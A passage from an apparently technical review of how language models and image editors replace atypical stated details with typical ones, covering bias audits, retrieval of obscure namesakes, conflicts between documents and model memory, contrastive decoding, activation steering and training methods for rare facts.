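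The ages of the people pictured also shifted. Older White women were 11.4 times as common in the pictures of disabled people as in pictures from prompts that mentioned no disability, and young White women were less than a third as common. Older people are more likely to be disabled, so a fair set of pictures would show some shift, though not necessarily one of this size.

Lichtenberg and colleagues scored pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and the groups of pictures with wheelchairs and blindfolds got the highest scores. An automated audit that used this score to select good pictures would be selecting stereotypes. An audit could also make the opposite error and count a picture as a failure because it shows no sign of a disability. Most deaf people look like anyone else, so a picture of a deaf person that could be of anyone is not a failure.

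Portrayals can also be too flattering. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models from 2024 or earlier to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post. Their 36 prompts combined six descriptions, such as "a person with blindness", with six activities, such as sharing the day's emotions. Each model answered every prompt ten times. The researchers compared the results with Reddit posts in which disabled people introduced themselves.

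The models' posts were much more positive than the real writers' posts and often left out the difficulties those writers described. Bombieri and colleagues also compared the models' posts with ones generated for imaginary people from prompts that did not mention a disability. These people were more strongly associated with careers and entertainment, so the models gave disabled people a narrower range of things to talk about.

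Reddit is not a neutral sample of disabled people's lives, since people often go there for support when things are going badly, and this may explain part of the difference in tone. More importantly for an audit, the models in this study wrote posts about invented people, so there were no correct answers to check the posts against. Such a study can show that a model's portrayals are too uniform or too cheerful, but it can't measure how often a model changes facts, and the two kinds of result should not be combined into one score.

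An auditor can use the design of *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) to test whether telling a model someone's demographic group changes how it treats their real account. The paper has a model summarise people's own life stories several times each, with and without a note of the teller's group. Because the story stays the same, a consistent difference between the two sets of summaries must come from the note. If the model adds hardship or courage that the teller never mentioned, it has again changed the facts.

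### Text removed before training

Developers filter their training text to remove abuse and pornography, but these filters can also remove ordinary text about particular groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters and three *guardrails*, models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs for harmful content. The audit used sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

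One filter, a list of sexual words that developers have used to clean well-known training sets, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. All three guardrails also flagged the sentences about transgender people more often, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. A filter based on a list of slurs flagged them less often, at 3.5% compared with 5.7% for cisgender people. For sentences that mentioned Central Americans, the sexual word list flagged 99.3%, but two other filters flagged only 8.1% and 0.4%. Rates this extreme may come from a few repeated words or pages, so someone should read the sentences before drawing conclusions about the region.

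These figures cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that filters remove three quarters of all text about transgender people. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. But the researchers had chosen many of these sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the filters' mistakes are probably less common in ordinary text.

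Filtering causes a different problem from overwriting. If a filter removes most of what people have written about a group, a model trained on the rest may never store facts about that group, and an audit of stated details won't detect the gap. Fixing this also requires a different repair, which is to change the filter and train again. Stranisci and colleagues measured what the filters flag but not how models trained on the remaining text behave, so the size of the effect on models is unknown.

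### Average accuracy or equal risk

People who accept these numbers can still disagree about what a fair system would do. One view is that a system should aim for average accuracy and follow base rates in its defaults, because departing from them causes more errors in total, as the reversed prompt did in the anatomy test. Steen and Markert similarly argue that a summary giving men and women equal space would misrepresent articles that are mostly about men, so they ask only that summaries be faithful and not make the imbalance worse.

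The opposing view is that averaging wrongly treats errors as interchangeable. A typing error can affect anyone, but an error triggered by a person's name or body can recur whenever that person deals with a system. At BART's error rates, a person with an Asian name who appears in ten summaries has a 76% chance of at least one wrong nationality, compared with 8% for a person with an American name. This assumes that the errors are independent. If they depend on the particular name, fewer people are affected, but those people are affected repeatedly. Each error may also do more harm. Morgan said that AI could wipe out in seconds the hospital appointments and bullying she had been through. Smoothing a colleague's skin would hardly have mattered as much.

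Much of this dispute disappears when the text states the detail clearly. If an article describes Minh Nguyen as German, the share of people called Nguyen who are German has almost no bearing on the answer. Both sides should want the model to keep the stated nationality, because doing so raises average accuracy and protects people with unusual combinations of name and country.

The main disagreement is about requests that leave the detail open. Any single picture of a disabled person, for example, will leave out most disabled people. A model that followed base rates would at least vary its pictures in proportion to the population, which is far from what the models in Lichtenberg and colleagues' test did. People who put more weight on visibility may want rare groups to appear more often than that. It also isn't always clear which population should count. One study compared how often a model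 completed "I am from" with a country's name to that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues object to this, asking why the model should match that distribution and not, for example, the countries its users come from.

Correcting the defaults can produce the opposite error. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and received pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was wrong. The tuning was reasonable for a request like "a photo of a doctor", but these users had stated the country and the period, and a default overrode those details, just as a default gives people with Asian names the wrong nationality.

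An audit with matched typical cases would catch such an overcorrection. It should also separate requests that state the detail from requests that leave it open. A change that improves variety in responses to the open requests without affecting the others is an improvement on either view of fairness. It has gone too far if it alters details that people have stated, whichever group those people belong to.

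### The audit table

The result of an audit should fit in a table with a row for each combination of group and detail. The auditor gets several outputs for each matched input and sorts them into the four outcomes. If an AI model does the sorting, people should check a sample from every group without knowing which system produced each output. The report should also give the number of different people in each row, because more outputs about the same 12 people don't add evidence about anyone else.

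The table below does this for the two studies with usable rates. It also shows the comparison groups' rates, since a rate of 72% means something different when the rate for everyone else is 44%. The rates for skin tone and race come from the AI judges.

| Group | Stated or visible detail | System | Rate of change | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with Asian names | Nationality in an article | BART | 13.4% of summaries | To the nationality the name suggests |
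| People with European names | Nationality in an article | BART | 7.6% of summaries | To the nationality the name suggests |
| People with American names | Nationality in an article | BART | 0.8% of summaries | To the nationality the name suggests |
| Black and Indian people | Skin tone in a photograph | Three image editors | 72% to 75% of edits | Lighter |
| East Asian people | Skin tone in a photograph | Three image editors | 54% of edits | Lighter |
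| White people | Skin tone in a photograph | Three image editors | 44% of edits | Lighter |
| Indian people | Apparent race in a photograph | Three image editors | 14% of edits | Mostly towards a White appearance |
| White people | Apparent race in a photograph | Three image editors | 1% of edits | Too few changes to tell |

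## Supplying the fact and getting the model to use it

If a model never stored a fact, or can't recall it, a system can fetch a document that states it. Many chatbots already do this with a web search. But retrieval doesn't change the model's prior, so the model can still fall back on the typical answer at several points in the process.

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) gives the example question "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" The question is about a musician who shares his name with the US president, and the answer is the trombone. A model can wrongly answer about the president or guess the piano, the most common instrument in the Wikidata database. To answer correctly, a system has to decide to search, find the musician's page, accept the fact stated there and use it in the answer.

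### Deciding whether to search

Searching takes time and can return a wrong page, so some systems search only when the model is likely to be wrong. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, proposed that the system search if the subject gets few page views and otherwise answer from memory. This rule fails for the musician. Looking up "Abe Lincoln" returns the president's page views, which are far above any sensible threshold, so the system skips the search.

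A confidence-based rule triggers a search when the model gives its own answer a low probability. It needs no lookup to decide whether to search, but it works only if the model is less confident about obscure subjects, and often it isn't. If the model wrongly assumes the question is about the president, its confidence reflects what it knows about the wrong man. Thinking can help a model recall a fact without a search, but only if the model has stored that fact.

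Popularity is also a weak guide to whether a retrieved document will change a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the best predictor is how changeable the fact is. Documents were less likely to change models' answers about facts that go out of date or are in dispute. Models most need fresh documents for these facts, so a system that searches for them must also check that the model used the documents it retrieves.

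For questions that name a person, searching every time is the safer default. The harm from an unnecessary search depends on how the model treats a wrong page, which researchers have measured.

### Finding the right Abe Lincoln

Most search systems work in one of two ways. Word-matching systems, such as BM25, score a page by the words it shares with the question and give more weight to rare words. *Dense retrievers* turn the question and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and pick the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. They can connect "musical instrument" with "trombonist", but a language model produces the embeddings, so that model's priors also affect the search.

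Early dense retrievers did badly with obscure names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a test made of simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR, a leading dense retriever of the time, returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 49.7% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for BM25. On a set of ordinary search questions, DPR had done better than BM25, at 80.1% to 64.4%. DPR did well on the most common names and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity.

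Rare names were only part of DPR's problem, since it could evidently handle unfamiliar names once it had learned the type of question. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained it on birthplace questions about other people, its accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. But the same training made it worse at ordinary search questions.

Word matching doesn't solve the Abe Lincoln problem either, because both men's pages match the name. Chen and colleagues grouped people who share a name and asked questions that each fit only one person in a group. The table shows how often each system ranked the right page first, and how often it ranked a namesake's page above the right one.

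| | Right page first, most famous person | Right page first, others | Namesake ranked higher, most famous person | Namesake ranked higher, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

BLINK and Bootleg are *entity linkers*, which try to work out whom a name refers to. For the trombone question, BLINK ranked the president first, then his assassin John Wilkes Booth, a musical called *Abe*, two pages about Nebraska and, in sixth place, the musician. Bootleg was the best of the four, but it found the right page every time for only 36.1% of names. Requiring a system to get every question about a name right is fairer than scoring each question separately, because a system that always returned the president would get all the questions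 about him right.

Newer dense retrievers now do about as well as word matching on obscure names. In *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025), two general-purpose models, bge-base and e5-base, scored 71.0% and 72.4% on EntityQuestions, while the word-matching method BM25 scored 71.2%. The researchers raised bge-base to 76.8% by adding information about the people and things a question names. Their system looks up each name in a dictionary of 7.2 million Wikipedia entries and gives the retriever an embedding for every possible match, so it can't help with a person who has no entry. For "Apple" it supplies embeddings for both the company and the fruit, and the retriever learns to weigh them by context. This ought to help with the two Lincolns, although the researchers didn't test shared names separately.

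Dense models are also getting better at picking the right entry from a list of candidates. *LELA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the correct entry in the top ten 89.9% of the time on an entity-linking test, compared with 65.0% for BM25. The 89.9% is an average over all entries, so the figure for obscure ones may be lower.

Stronger models, however, have a different bias. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that search models favour passages containing the expected answer. They tested eight models on pairs of one-sentence passages. For a question about the citizenship of a man called Mukul Roy, one passage gave India and the other Bulgaria. Both passages address the question, so a model without this bias would rank each type higher about half the time. DPR ranked the passage with the expected answer higher in 62.5% of pairs,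 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 94.6%.

In a harder version, the expected answer appeared in a sentence about something else, such as the country where Roy died. Qwen3-Embedding-8B still ranked this sentence above the one about his citizenship in 65.0% of pairs, compared with 36.6% for DPR. The rate was 41% for birthplaces but 88% for native languages. A search about the actor Daniel Ceccaldi could therefore favour a page that mentions Italian over one stating that he spoke French.

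These percentages aren't error rates for everyday searches, because Avigad and colleagues used only pairs in which the model already leaned towards the expected answer, and the alternative was usually false. But they found the same preference on questions with several correct answers, where nothing justifies it. A page stating an atypical fact may therefore never reach the language model.

The language model can cause the same problem by writing a bad search query, for instance "Abraham Lincoln musical instrument". A safer query keeps the user's wording and adds known details about the person, such as an occupation or a date, but not the expected answer. A tester who checks the search results should count famous and obscure subjects separately.

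### Reading a page that contradicts the prior

If the search has worked and the musician's page is in the prompt, the model should accept what the page says about the trombone, but it shouldn't accept everything it reads. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall that in May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because it had retrieved a joke from a forum.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both kinds of error. They asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one that contained either the right answer or an altered one. The table covers the cases where either the model's first answer or the document was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

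| | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept own answer | Document wrong: followed it | Document wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 7.4% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 52.9% | 20.8% |

These models seldom rejected a correct document, and accepting a wrong one was a much more common error. They were less likely to accept a document when it was further from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It accepted a document that gave the correct 30 mg and one that gave 45 mg, but not one that gave 300 mg. The models were also less likely to accept a document when they were more confident in their own answer.

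That is reasonable behaviour, but the models would resist a true but very unusual fact in the same way. Wu and colleagues didn't select their correct documents for being surprising, so the 4% to 7% probably understates how often these models would reject atypical facts.

The table also helps in deciding whether to search. Let *q* be the share of these one-sided cases in which the document is right. Without a search, the model is right in the remaining 1 − *q*. With a search, Claude Opus is right in 0.901*q* + 0.585(1 − *q*), which is higher when *q* exceeds about 32%. For GPT-4o, the threshold is about 43%. A model is seldom right unaided about an obscure musician, so even a mediocre search would have been worthwhile. For a well-known subject, a poor search could easily have lowered accuracy.

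*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results that seemed to conflict. In a 2021 study, models kept their own answer 47% of the time, while in a later one they followed the document 96% of the time. The 2021 study only swapped a name in an existing passage, whereas the later one used documents that made a fluent case for the false answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, a model is more likely to accept the trombone from a full paragraph about the musician than from a bare database entry.

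Newer models still follow plausible documents that are wrong. The same paper reports a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible document contradicted it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five could answer, and gave them documents arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models adopted the wrong answer most of the time, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others.

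The models mentioned a conflict in only about a third of their responses in that test. When Luo and colleagues put the documents into realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the open models often noted the conflict in their thinking and then left it out of the answer. A developer who can read the thinking should check it for these notes.

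None of these studies measures how often a leading model from 2026 follows a document that is both surprising and true. The false documents are a reasonable but imperfect substitute, since both kinds of document contradict the model's memory. On that basis, current models would probably accept the page about the trombonist. They would be more likely to reject a true statement that looks implausible, as many atypical facts do.

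### Amplifying the neglected words

A model may have the right page in its prompt and still answer "piano". The easiest fix is to tell it not to rely on prior knowledge, which worked well on some tasks with Llama 3 8B. If that fails and the developer can see the model's probabilities, they can try *contrastive decoding*, which runs the model with and without the words it neglected, measures how much those words changed each token's probability, and enlarges the change.

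Let *X* be the full prompt and *X*′ the prompt without the neglected words. For each possible next token *y*,

shift(*y*) = log p(*y* | *X*) − log p(*y* | *X*′)

The shift is positive if the words made the token more likely. The corrected score adds a multiple of it:

score(*y*) = log p(*y* | *X*) + α × shift(*y*)

This is closely related to Bayes' rule. The probabilities without the neglected words serve as the prior, and the difference between two tokens' shifts is the log likelihood ratio as the model has weighed it. For two competing tokens, the corrected score therefore gives

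log odds = log prior odds + (1 + α) × log likelihood ratio

If the model had given the evidence only half its proper weight, α = 1 would restore the full weight exactly.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the neglected words are the musician's page and only two tokens are possible.

| | Piano | Trombone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the page | 95% | 5% |
| Probability with the page | 60% | 40% |
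| With ÷ without | 0.63 | 8 |
| Corrected probability, α = 1 | 11% | 89% |

With α = 1, each token's score corresponds to the square of its probability with the page, divided by its probability without it. That gives 0.6² / 0.95 = 0.38 for the piano and 0.4² / 0.05 = 3.2 for the trombone. Dividing each by their sum gives the last row. The page alone made the trombone eight times as likely, which wasn't quite enough to overcome the prior, but the correction puts the trombone ahead.

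CoDA, a method from Zhang and colleagues' work on overshadowing, removes the prior altogether by ranking tokens by the shift alone. It would also rank the trombone first here, by 8 to 0.63.

Ranking by the shift alone can favor a token that is still very unlikely. If the page happened to raise "bassoon" from 0.01% to 0.5%, the ratio would be 50, and "bassoon" would rank first. CoDA therefore considers only tokens with at least 1% of the leading token's probability. With "piano" at 60%, the cutoff is 0.6%, which excludes "bassoon". It would also exclude "trombone" if the model had put it below 0.6%, so CoDA can't recover an answer to which the model gives very little probability.

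Typical cases can suffer as well. Suppose that an irrelevant phrase raises the trombone from 5% to 6% and lowers the piano from 95% to 94%. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.99, so the shift alone favours the trombone, even though the model was 94% sure of the piano and had no good reason to change. With α = 1, the trombone would get only about 7%. CoDA tries to prevent such errors by masking parts of the prompt in turn and correcting only for words that seem overshadowed, so a lot depends on how well it detects them. An earlier version of the method, in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, predicted errors with an F1 score of up to 82%. (F1 combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of errors caught.)

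### What CoDA's gains measure

CoDA's published gains on three datasets are 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 percentage points over *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token each time. Each gain is the best result for its dataset.

| Share of answers correct | Greedy | Step-by-step reasoning | DoLa | CoDA | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, synthetic statements (Mistral-7B) | 21.6% | not reported | 34.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
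| Memo Trap, proverbs (Llama-2-7B) | 28.8% | 30.1% | 32.5% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap (Llama-2-7B) | 8.5% | 19.2% | 13.8% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

DoLa is another contrastive method, which compares a model's later layers with its earlier ones. CoDA beat it in every test, but the baselines were low, and in all three rows the model was still wrong more than half the time. Gains on the other Memo Trap tasks were smaller, between 5.5 and 9.2 points. CoDA also recovered less as the common statements became more dominant.

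The NQ-Swap result means something different from the others, because that dataset replaces the answer in a document with another name and marks the model correct if it repeats the replacement. A higher score therefore shows that the model follows documents more readily, whether or not they are true. That is a real improvement for someone with trustworthy documents, but it may not be for someone using web pages.

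Pham and Tran measured the harm such methods can do on a test called GRACE, which gives a model the same question with right, missing, wrong or contradictory information. The methods they tested included CAD, which applies the corrected score above to the whole document, and AdaCAD, which uses a larger α when the document has changed the model's probabilities more. When Llama-3.1-8B was given wrong documents for questions it could answer unaided, it gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Accuracy was only 11% to 13% for all three, so amplification had mostly turned abstentions into errors.

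AdaCAD fails because a large change in the probabilities shows that the document and the model disagree, but not which is right. When the document was wrong, AdaCAD's average α was 0.375 if the model's own answer was correct and 0.367 if it wasn't.

How much this matters depends on the documents. If a share π of them are right, any fixed method has an expected score of

π × score on right documents + (1 − π) × score on wrong documents

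where the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On right documents, AdaCAD scored 66.8 and ordinary decoding 55.7. On wrong ones, AdaCAD scored about −61 and ordinary decoding −19.1. AdaCAD therefore comes out ahead only if roughly four in five documents are right. A hospital's own records might pass that test, while an open web search for an obscure person might not.

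Pham and Tran's alternative has the model list relevant facts it learned in training before it answers from the document. A small trained network assigns a confidence to each fact, and the user estimates how often documents are right. The system then combines the model's facts with the document or abstains. On GRACE it scored 45.3 with a Qwen model, compared with 29.4 for the best rival method, and took about five seconds per question. But on questions about housing law, where the Qwen model was wrong 60% of the time by itself, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary reading. For the trombonist, about whom the model may have learned nothing, listing facts first would add little.

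### Steering internal activations

*Activation steering* changes the numbers inside the model instead of the probabilities that come out. In its simplest form, researchers record a model's activations (the internal numbers for a given input) on examples of the behaviour they want and on examples of the opposite. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector, *v*. During use, they add it to the activations *h* at chosen places in the network:

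new *h* = *h* + ε*v*

where ε sets the strength. To make a model follow documents, the examples would contrast answers taken from a document with answers taken from memory.

The hard part is choosing where to add the vector. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on each layer's activations to find the layers that best separate the two behaviours. They compared steering with other methods on Llama 3 8B, using NQ-Swap and a similar dataset, MacNoise.

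| | Answers matching the document, NQ-Swap | Answers matching the document, MacNoise | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.7% | 69.4% | None |
| Examples in the prompt | 73.4% | 51.8% | Prompt |
| CAD | 65.7% | 78.7% | Token probabilities |
| DoLa | 44.3% | 68.5% | Internal layers |
| SpARE (earlier steering method) | 77.7% | 92.2% | Internal activations |
| REAL | 80.2% | 92.8% | Internal activations |

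Steering did best on both datasets, but SpARE already achieved most of the improvement. Putting examples in the prompt came close on NQ-Swap and required no access to the model's internals. On MacNoise, the same kind of prompt made the model follow documents less often, so it needs testing on the documents a system will use.

Steering can also push the model toward its memory instead of the document. On NQ-Swap, this raised the share of answers that matched the model's memory from 26.6% to 49.3%. Someone still has to choose the direction, and the method doesn't show whether the document or the memory is right.

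Steering the wrong part of a model can make it less accurate. An older method, ITI, lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 40.2% to 24.5%, while REAL raised it to 44.4%. Training REAL took only about three minutes and 1.6 GB of memory per layer. The main obstacle is access, because the steering vectors in this comparison relied on additional networks whose weights were public only for Llama 3 8B.

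### Choosing a repair

Developers with limited access to a model can't use many of these methods. Anyone can change the search or the prompt. Contrastive decoding requires the probabilities of the candidate tokens at every step and control over which one comes next, so it won't work with a service that returns only finished text. Steering requires running the model's weights on hardware the developer controls.

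The table's last column matters most when typical cases greatly outnumber atypical ones. Some of its entries are expected rather than measured risks, because few of these studies report results on matched typical cases.

| Symptom | Method to try | Cost and access | Possible harm to typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system answers from memory about an obscure person | Search whenever a question names a person | One search per question; any model | A wrong page can replace a correct answer |
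| The search returns a famous namesake | Add known details to the query, or use an entity linker | Low; a linker needs a list of people and things | Searches for the famous person may return the obscure one |
| The right page ranks too low | Fetch more pages, using both word matching and a dense retriever | Longer prompts; control of the search | Extra pages can distract the model; four more lowered accuracy in ClashEval |
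| The right page is in the prompt, but the answer ignores it | Tell the model to rely on the page and to report any conflict | A few extra words; any model | It may follow wrong pages more often |
| Prompting fails, and the documents are reliable | Contrastive decoding with a small α | About twice the computation; token probabilities | Severe if documents are wrong: errors rose from 20% to 48% with CAD |
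| Prompting fails, and the developer runs the model | Activation steering | Training for each model; weights and activations | It favours one source every time, and a poor choice of location lowers accuracy |
| The model repeats errors from unreliable pages | Record its own answer first, then weigh both sources | Several calls, about five seconds per question; a trained selector | It can do worse than ordinary reading where the model knows little |

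## Training models to keep uncommon facts

Retrieval has to find the right page again for every question. Training can instead store a fact in the model's parameters, or make the model more likely to follow unusual evidence. But training costs far more than improving the search, and it can change answers to unrelated questions. Developers can change the pretraining text, continue pretraining on chosen documents, or fine-tune the finished model.

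### Repeating rare documents

The simplest method is *upsampling*, showing the model some documents more often than others. The overshadowing experiments give a reason to expect this to help, because errors rose with the ratio of common statements to rare ones. If five statements lead to "Dubai" and one leads to "Istanbul", using five copies of the Istanbul statement lowers the ratio to 1.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that models memorized frequent facts at the expense of infrequent ones. The models partly forgot the facts they learned first when they were later trained on a different kind. Developers should therefore spread rare documents throughout pretraining rather than put them all in one early batch.

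Training a model on repeated exact copies of a text reliably makes it better at reproducing that text, but *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that too much repetition can make the model worse overall. A model may also learn to recite a sentence about a band's bassist and still fail to name him when asked a short question.

### Rewriting one document in many forms

A well-known fact appears in training data in thousands of wordings, from news reports to quiz questions. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to create the same variety for 265 articles and short books, totaling only 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. It is then given the document again with two or three items from the list and writes a text about how they are related. Ten items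 make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the model can write many different texts about even a short document.

GPT-4 wrote the new text, which expanded the collection to 455 million tokens, about 350 times its original size. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it multiple-choice questions about the books, without showing it the books. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Guessing would give 25%. Training on the original text alone made the model less accurate than it had been before. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but adding more of them soon brought little improvement.

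To explain the gain, Yang and colleagues treat a document as a set of links between names. If it links A to B and B to C, EntiGraph can write a text that links A directly to C. Suppose each new text has a chance *a* of supplying a particular link. After *t* texts, the chance that the model has seen it is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*t*

If *a* is 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 texts. If *a* is 0.01%, it is only 1% after 100 texts and 10% after 1,000. Accuracy should therefore rise quickly at first, then slowly, and finally level off, because rewriting cannot supply a link that doesn't follow from the document. A curve of this form fitted the measured accuracies closely.

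*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model also generates its own study strategies. Given a document, the model lists ways to learn it, such as putting the events on a timeline, and applies each one to produce training text. Lin and colleagues compared Active Reading with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 3,449 obscure SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and a second set of questions about company filings. Each rewriting method generated about 4 billion words.

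| Share of questions answered correctly | Wikipedia questions | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, with the type of test named | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No further training, document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

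The generated questions covered the tested answers at least as well as Active Reading did, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues attribute it to variety, since the Active Reading texts about the same document shared fewer phrases with one another.

This training requires a lot of generated text. The Wikipedia test used about 0.1% of all articles, with more than half a million generated words for each. Accuracy on these questions also fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles. One of the weaker models answered "Geoffrey Hinton" when asked who had won a certain engineering award in 2010. Hinton was named in the same article but had won in another year, so the model had learned that he was associated with the award but not who won it in 2010. A higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary pretraining text restored accuracy,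 though Lin and colleagues don't know why the ordinary text helps.

They then rewrote all 6 million Wikipedia articles, producing 1 trillion tokens. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model called WikiExpert on 8 trillion tokens, half of them from ordinary text. Its score on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than the 17.1% scored by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. But its scores fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on math word problems and from 48.0% to 39.4% on programming tasks.

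Limited storage may be part of the reason. *Predictable Confabulations* cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, WikiExpert could store 16 billion bits, or about 2,700 per article. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, so many small facts per article would fit, but everything else the model knows has to share that space. Badhe and colleagues add that when a model stores more features than it can keep separate, the interference mainly affects the rare ones.

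*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler method, which uses seven fixed prompts that ask for texts such as a mind map, a case study or a discussion between two readers. With equal amounts of training text, it matched or beat both EntiGraph and Active Reading. In one setting, increasing the number of rewrites per passage from 5 to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.7%. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the texts. Tang and colleagues found that this worked well for small amounts of text, but that the texts became too alike as the amount grew. *KItCAT* (2026) changes the training instead of the text, by corrupting part of what the model reads while it learns to predict the next word. Combining this with paraphrases or EntiGraph texts improved results further.

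These studies test obscure facts and don't report results for atypical ones separately. The distinction matters because a language model writes the new texts, and its priors may lead it to replace an atypical fact with a typical one. If it rewrites a report about a patient with a fused kidney, some versions may mention "both kidneys", and training on them will teach the error. Yang and colleagues checked some of the generated texts for a few books and found no mistakes, but warn that harder material could produce some. Before training, a developer should search the new texts for the atypical detail and for the typical one that might have replaced it.

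Giving a model the relevant document can work better than training it on the facts. On the questions about the 265 books and articles, retrieval without extra training scored 60.4%, EntiGraph without retrieval 56.2%, and the two together 62.6%. For company filings, putting the document in the prompt worked far better than any of the training methods. Storing facts in the parameters makes most sense where a search is impossible or too slow.

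### When fine-tuning on new facts does harm

The methods above train on documents. Fine-tuning often uses questions paired with answers, and teaching new facts in that form can make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures. The model learned unfamiliar answers much more slowly than familiar ones. Its mistakes about facts it had known before increased roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar examples it learned. Stopping early avoided much of the harm, because the model had by then learned most of the familiar examples and few of the unfamiliar ones.

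A plausible explanation is that training on an unfamiliar example rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for, so the model learns to guess as well as learning the fact. Two later studies are consistent with this. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) found that fine-tuning on little-known facts gave worse accuracy than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when all the facts had appeared in pretraining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that models answer unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to answer unfamiliar examples, so a model trained to answer those examples with "I don't know" tends to give the same answer to other unfamiliar questions.

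WikiExpert shows that a model can learn many new facts without losing old ones. Its accuracy on ordinary trivia questions rose from 64.3% to 68.5%. It learned from varied documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, not from bare answers. However, Lin and colleagues counted only correct answers, so their results don't show whether the model also became more likely to guess. For now, it is safer to teach new facts through documents and to keep question-and-answer training for facts the model already knows.

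### How one surprising text spreads

Training on even one document can affect a model's answers on other subjects. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a text in which vermilion was the colour most often associated with joy. Afterwards the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. This is the reverse of overwriting, because an unusual association displaced the usual answers.

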